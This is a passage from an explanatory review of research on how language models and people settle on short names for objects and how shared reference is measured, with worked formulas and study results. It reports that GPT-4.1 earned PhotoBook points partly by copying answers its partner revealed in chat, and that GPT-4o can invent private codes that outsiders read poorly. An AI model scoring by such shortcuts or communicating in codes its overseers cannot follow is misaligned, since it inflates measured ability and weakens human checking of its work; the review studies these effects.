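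The trained model was also always the speaker. Its human partners could click on a picture but couldn't suggest a name, so the study doesn't show whether the model would adopt a partner's name for a picture. This is a serious gap, because when GPT-5 played tangrams with people, they often proposed short names that it ignored.

Both partners also saw the same images. If Dana and the robot stand on opposite sides of the counter, the same pressure for brevity could shorten "the mug on your left" to "the left mug", dropping the word "your", which shows whose left is meant.

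### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught models to shorten repeated references using examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character mentioned something at length and later referred to it more briefly. Training favoured the full version for the first mention and the brief version for the later one. Training on the first mention is important because a model that learned only to be brief might use shorthand before its partner could know what it referred to.

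The researchers tested the models in a word game. The speaker described one of four related items, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini had to pick it out. Over six repetitions, Gemma-2-9B's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Human speakers' messages shrank to 17 characters. The models' accuracy improved during the game and ended close to that of the original models.

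That human figure leaves out 35.5% of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these participants misread the instructions. But Vaduguru and colleagues found similar speakers in their own study (9 out of 30 with photographs and 6 out of 12 with tangrams), and listeners took longer to respond to them. So people don't always form stable names either.

A second test was closer to everyday use. Models had to complete an assistant's answer to a question about a public service, using an official document and the conversation so far. The trained Gemma referred back more concisely than the original in 121 of 481 cases and less concisely in 45, with most of the rest tied. The test measured only whether the wording was shorter, not whether the person asking would have understood it.

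A model trained on scripts learns when to shorten references by copying people, and Hua and colleagues note that it doesn't weigh the benefits and drawbacks itself. A model trained on simulated games instead learns from whether its partner understood, but only from the kinds of partners it trained with. Neither study tested whether the model would return to a fuller description when its partner seemed confused.

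### Names that outsiders can't read

Dana may be happy with a shorthand that nobody else in the house can follow. It is a bigger problem if two agents use one and she has to check their work. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much outsiders understand by telling GPT-4o to invent private languages for describing flags. Fifteen people and a separate copy of GPT-4o then tried to pick the right flag from ten without seeing the vocabulary:

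| Description | People | GPT-4o without the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, up to five words | 85% | 97% |
| One word from a concise invented language | 43% | 71% |
| Up to five words from a deliberately obscure language | 31% | 53% |

When GPT-4o had the vocabulary, it read even the obscure language with 98% accuracy. A typical description was "Plo Rond Cen", for yellow ovals in the centre of a light blue flag.

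The comparison between ordinary and concise language is uneven, since one allowed five words and the other only one. The study also doesn't show that agents will develop private codes during normal work, because the researchers asked for such codes. But GPT-4o did coin words such as "blorple" when told to describe a flag in one word of ordinary language.

Another copy of the same model understood all three kinds of description better than people did. A developer who uses a copy to check whether an agent's shorthand is readable will therefore tend to overestimate how well people can follow it. The check needs human readers who did not take part in the original exchange.

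### When to propose a name, adopt one or start again

The safest time for an agent to propose a short name is after a longer description has worked. The agent should shorten the description by dropping words, as people usually do. In a sample of word games from Hua and colleagues, 66% of people's changes dropped a phrase and kept the rest, and only 15% switched to a new feature. The agent should keep the words that set the object apart. In earlier work that Hawkins and colleagues cite, people were more likely to keep "skater" than "guy" or "leg", which also fitted other figures. If the agent and the person have different views, the name should also make sense from both.

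If Dana offers a name first, the robot should normally adopt it. She has to remember the name, while the robot can easily store it. Changing a name she already uses would also slow her down, as Metzing and Brennan found with human listeners. If the robot isn't sure which mug "Grandad's" is, it can ask once and record the answer. The evidence for adopting names comes mainly from studies of people, because the trained models described here had no opportunity to adopt a partner's name.

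The robot should go back to a full description when Dana's sister takes over, when a second white mug appears or when Dana hesitates. The evidence is strongest for the change of partner. A change of task can also matter. *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* gives the example of "try the red piece". This is clear during a jigsaw puzzle if the other red pieces plainly don't fit, but it might not be clear once the puzzle is back in its box.

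Predicting when a person will have forgotten a name is harder, because each experiment with models lasted only one game. After a long gap, the robot could add a reminder, as in "Grandad's, the white mug". The reminder adds only three words and lets Dana object if she had another mug in mind.

Dana's agent at work can use the same approach. Dana and the agent might call db-test-12 "the trial database" while they discuss it, but the log should record the exact identifier for colleagues who never heard the nickname. Before deleting anything, the agent should confirm the target with a full description, even if the nickname has always worked.

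## How can shared reference be measured?

Suppose Dana has asked for "the trial database" ten times, and her agent has opened the right one every time. They seem to share the name, but the agent could have succeeded for other reasons. The server may have held only one test database, or Dana may have added the creation date each time, which was enough to identify the database without the nickname. If the requests had come from another copy of the agent's model instead of Dana, the two copies might have linked the phrase to the same database because they had learned from the same data.

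Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, so researchers also measure how much a pair says, which words it reuses and when it asks.

### Accuracy and effort

Accuracy is the share of objects that a pair gets right. Some of those successes are luck, which a simple correction removes on average:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In COSMIC, the test in which two agents talk about a room, guessing gives a score of 30%. Correcting for guessing turns the students' score of 95% into 0.93 and the best model's 72% into 0.60.

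A pair can also succeed by describing everything at length, so researchers count words and turns. A falling word count often means that partners have built up names, but it can also mean that they have stopped checking. In the study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's instructions got shorter over the four puzzles when it couldn't see the board, but the pairs got no more accurate. The researchers think the model was just doing less to establish understanding.

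Counting only the content words that describe the object, and leaving out remarks like "okay, next one", is more precise. But even this measure can mislead. In the basket game of Zeng and colleagues, pairs in which GPT-5.2 directed a person shortened their descriptions by about 37 words per round, the same rate as human pairs, but became much less accurate as they did so.

### Overlap between rounds

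If partners have settled on a name, they should keep using its words. Zeng and colleagues measure this by comparing the description of an object with the one from the round before:

overlap = content words that also appear in the previous description / content words in the new description

Suppose Dana first says "the tall white mug with the chipped handle", which has five content words (tall, white, mug, chipped, handle). In the next round she says "the chipped white mug". All three of its content words appeared before, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1. Other descriptions of the same mug would score differently:

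| Second description | Content words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "The chipped white mug" | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| "The tall white mug with the chipped handle" | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| "The pale cup with the broken handle" | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Repeating a long description in full scores as high on overlap as reusing a good short name, so Zeng and colleagues considered overlap together with length. In their study, overlap was at least 60% in AI pairs and above 50% in human pairs. The AI pairs were mostly repeating long descriptions, but on overlap alone they would seem to have settled on names at least as well as people.

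A common alternative, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two descriptions combined. "The chipped white mug" scores only 3/5 = 0.6 on this index, so partners score lower when they drop words they no longer need.

Both formulas also miss synonyms, as the pale cup shows. Zeng and colleagues used only the director's descriptions, so a director who ignored everything the matcher said could still score 1. To find out whether partners adopt each other's words, researchers have to compare what both partners say.

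Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean failure. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) found that people in everyday conversation repeat each other's grammatical constructions less often than chance would predict. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites research in which partners' word choices became less similar even as they understood each other better. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

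### Near-human scores, unlike conversations

Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, combined several measures in a game called PhotoBook. Each partner sees three photographs of similar scenes and has to work out which of them the other partner also has. The photographs return in later rounds, so names can develop. Three models each played 50 games with a copy of themselves, and the researchers compared these 150 games with recordings of people:

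| Pair | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

The first of four measures, grounding efficiency, consists of the score and the number of words and turns used. GPT-4.1 came close to the human score, although guessing alone would earn 9 points. People took many short turns, while GPT-4.1 took a few long ones.

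The second measure used a model trained on captioned images to score how well the words matched the picture. It didn't predict success. People's descriptions matched the pictures least well, because they dropped details as the game went on, yet people did best at the game. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* likewise reports AI pairs that got only 10% to 30% right even though their directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate.

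The third measure counted words that a speaker added or substituted when describing a photograph again. It ignored words that the speaker dropped, which avoids the problem with the Jaccard index. The rate of new words fell for every kind of pair, but most steeply for people. However, this result is based on only about 55% of the descriptions, because the program that picked them out missed the rest.

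The fourth measure compared whole conversations with human ones, and GPT-4o-mini's were the most similar. This is weak evidence about shared reference, since an agent could sound nothing like a person and still be easy to understand.

Imai and colleagues also found that some of the models' points came from copying. Players marked each of their three photographs as shared or not shared, and the models often revealed their answers in the chat. In 56 of the 150 rounds examined, both players had the same correct answers, such as "shared, not shared, shared", so a player who copied the partner's list would be right without knowing which photographs they had in common. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher (out of 6) in these rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses cut the difference to 0.26.

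### Would the words match with any partner?

To find out whether overlap comes from a pair's shared history, researchers can compare it with the overlap between partners who never met. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang and colleagues did this for 42 human pairs and 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents that had played a tangram game. They built artificial pairs as follows:

1. Take a round from one pair, such as the seventh, in which the target was a figure like a dinosaur.
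2. Search another pair's game for rounds with the same target at nearly the same point, at most one or two rounds earlier or later.
3. Keep the rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. If there are none, drop the limit on turns, and then the condition on outcome. The conditions on target and position always apply.
4. Choose the round with the lowest mismatch.
5. Repeat this for the rest of the game, and join the matched rounds into an artificial pair. Each real pair contributes to only one artificial pair.

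In the strictest version of the procedure, the mismatch is:

mismatch = 1.5 × difference in position + difference in total turns + difference in director's turns + difference in matcher's turns

Suppose the director took two turns and the matcher took one in the seventh round, and the candidate is another pair's eighth round, in which each person took two turns. The mismatch is 1.5 × 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3.5.

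The program added up these scores, with a bonus for equal outcomes, and combined the two pairs with the highest total. This favours pairs with many matching rounds, but it can also favour worse matches. The limits kept this problem small, since no matched rounds were more than two positions apart.

Wang and colleagues then looked for turns containing a phrase that both partners used, treating close variants such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same. About one turn in five contained such a phrase in real human pairs. Shared phrases were rare in the artificial pairs, with only 14 found in 204 rounds. The odds of a shared phrase were almost seven times as high in real human pairs.

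For GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained a shared phrase in real pairs, compared with 98.2% in artificial pairs, so this overlap is not evidence that the agents reached an agreement with a particular partner.

However, this doesn't prove that the agents had no such agreements. Their turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and almost any two long descriptions of the same figure will share a phrase. With overlap already at 98%, a partner's influence could hardly raise it further. A second measure, of how much wording the agents reused over time, did differ modestly between real and artificial pairs in the middle rounds. Repeating the comparison with agents that keep their descriptions short would be a better test.

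The method may also exaggerate the drop for people. The researchers matched human rounds by the figure's outline, so one pair's target could be orange and the other's blue, but they matched agents' rounds by the exact piece. All the agents had also seen boards from the same game, which gave strangers more to agree on. The researchers had to leave out 31% of the human rounds because the matcher had said nothing, and those may include the rounds in which names worked best.

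Wang and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic check, not a causal test. It can show that a pair's words depend on their history, but partners can use the same words and mean different things.

### Confidence, questions and knowing when to stop

An agent's handling of doubt needs measures of its own. Calibration is the match between how sure an agent says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort cases into groups by stated confidence and calculate:

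calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose Dana's robot reports 90% confidence on 60 requests and gets 48 of them right (80%). It reports 60% confidence on 40 others and gets 24 right (60%). Weighting each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the requests gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A robot that got the same 72 requests right but said "72% sure" every time would have an error of 0, so researchers should also check whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

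Noticing ambiguity and asking about it also need separate scores. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, and did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy score the decision to ask in their shopping game with two shares. Precision is the share of games with a question that really were ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous games in which the agent asked. The F1 score combines them:

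F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The untrained model asked in about 1,087 games, of which only about 204 were ambiguous, so its precision was 19%. There were 782 ambiguous games in all, so its recall was 26%, and its F1 was 0.22. Simple rules for the same model did better on some measures and worse on others:

| Rule | F1 | Ambiguous games with no question | Correct object | Reward |
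|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 74% | 78% | 0.486 |
| Never ask | 0 | 100% | 79% | 0.584 |
| Ask when confidence is below 0.6 | 0.75 | 40% | 85% | 0.646 |
| Always ask once | 0.48 | 0% | 89% | 0.684 |

The agent that always asked had a much lower F1 than the one that asked when unsure, but it earned a higher reward. F1 does not weight errors by their consequences, and this game penalizes a wrong answer far more than an unnecessary question.

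Counting missed questions also doesn't separate lucky guesses from mistakes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore report how often an agent answers an ambiguous request wrongly without asking, which they call "hallucinated certainty". The untrained model did this in 52% of the ambiguous games. In another 22% it didn't ask but happened to be right.

For requests that need several questions, a "hit" means that the agent asked exactly as many as an oracle would. In games that needed three or more, the trained system BACE scored a hit 83% of the time but also named the right object only 56% of the time. Reporting both figures shows separately whether an agent stops asking at the right point and how well it uses the answers.

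When the speaker and listener see different parts of a situation, researchers also have to decide whose view determines whether a request is ambiguous. The robot should get credit for asking about "the mug with the logo", even though the phrase fits only one of the mugs Dana can see.

### A test for partners with different views

A test of shared reference between a person and an agent should first make sure that neither can succeed alone. Sikarwar and colleagues removed any COSMIC question that a large model answered correctly three times out of three using only the Answerer's picture. This filter is loose, because a question the model gets right 70% of the time from that picture would still remain about two times in three (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66). More attempts, and attempts with no picture at all, would catch more of these questions.

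The test should also record what each partner takes a phrase to mean. After randomly chosen descriptions, both partners could privately mark the object they have in mind and say whether they think the other has the same one. This would reveal misunderstandings that might go unnoticed when the final answer is correct. Asking after every description would give a more complete record, but it would probably make people unusually careful.

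Real people should play both roles with the agent, since accuracy in the basket game collapsed only when the model directed a person. Existing tests each meet some of these three requirements:

| Test | Needs both views | Records each party's meaning | People and models paired in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC, Sikarwar and colleagues | Yes, with a loose filter | No | No |
| PhotoBook, Imai and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through each player's "shared" marks | No |
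| Map Task, Li and colleagues | Not for every phrase, but the maps differ | Yes, labelled afterwards | No |
| Puzzle, Poelitz and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through the target and the placement | Yes |
| Baskets, Zeng and colleagues | Partly, since only the director knows the order | Partly, through the target and the placement | Yes |
| Tangrams, Jones and colleagues | No, both see the same figures | Partly, through the target and the choice | Yes |

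None of these six tests measures what an agent does when its partner changes. A test could replace the first person with a newcomer after several rounds, then bring the first person back. An agent that keeps track of its partners should give the newcomer fuller descriptions and return to the short names with the first person. This would be a more direct test than the artificial pairs, which only approximate a change of partner.

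The six tests don't vary the stakes for the same request either, although Ji and colleagues did so for coding agents. Researchers could present the same scene once with a penalty of 1 point for a mistake and once with a penalty of 20, and check whether the agent asks more often when the penalty is higher. Paying the human partners by points would give them a reason to be more careful too.
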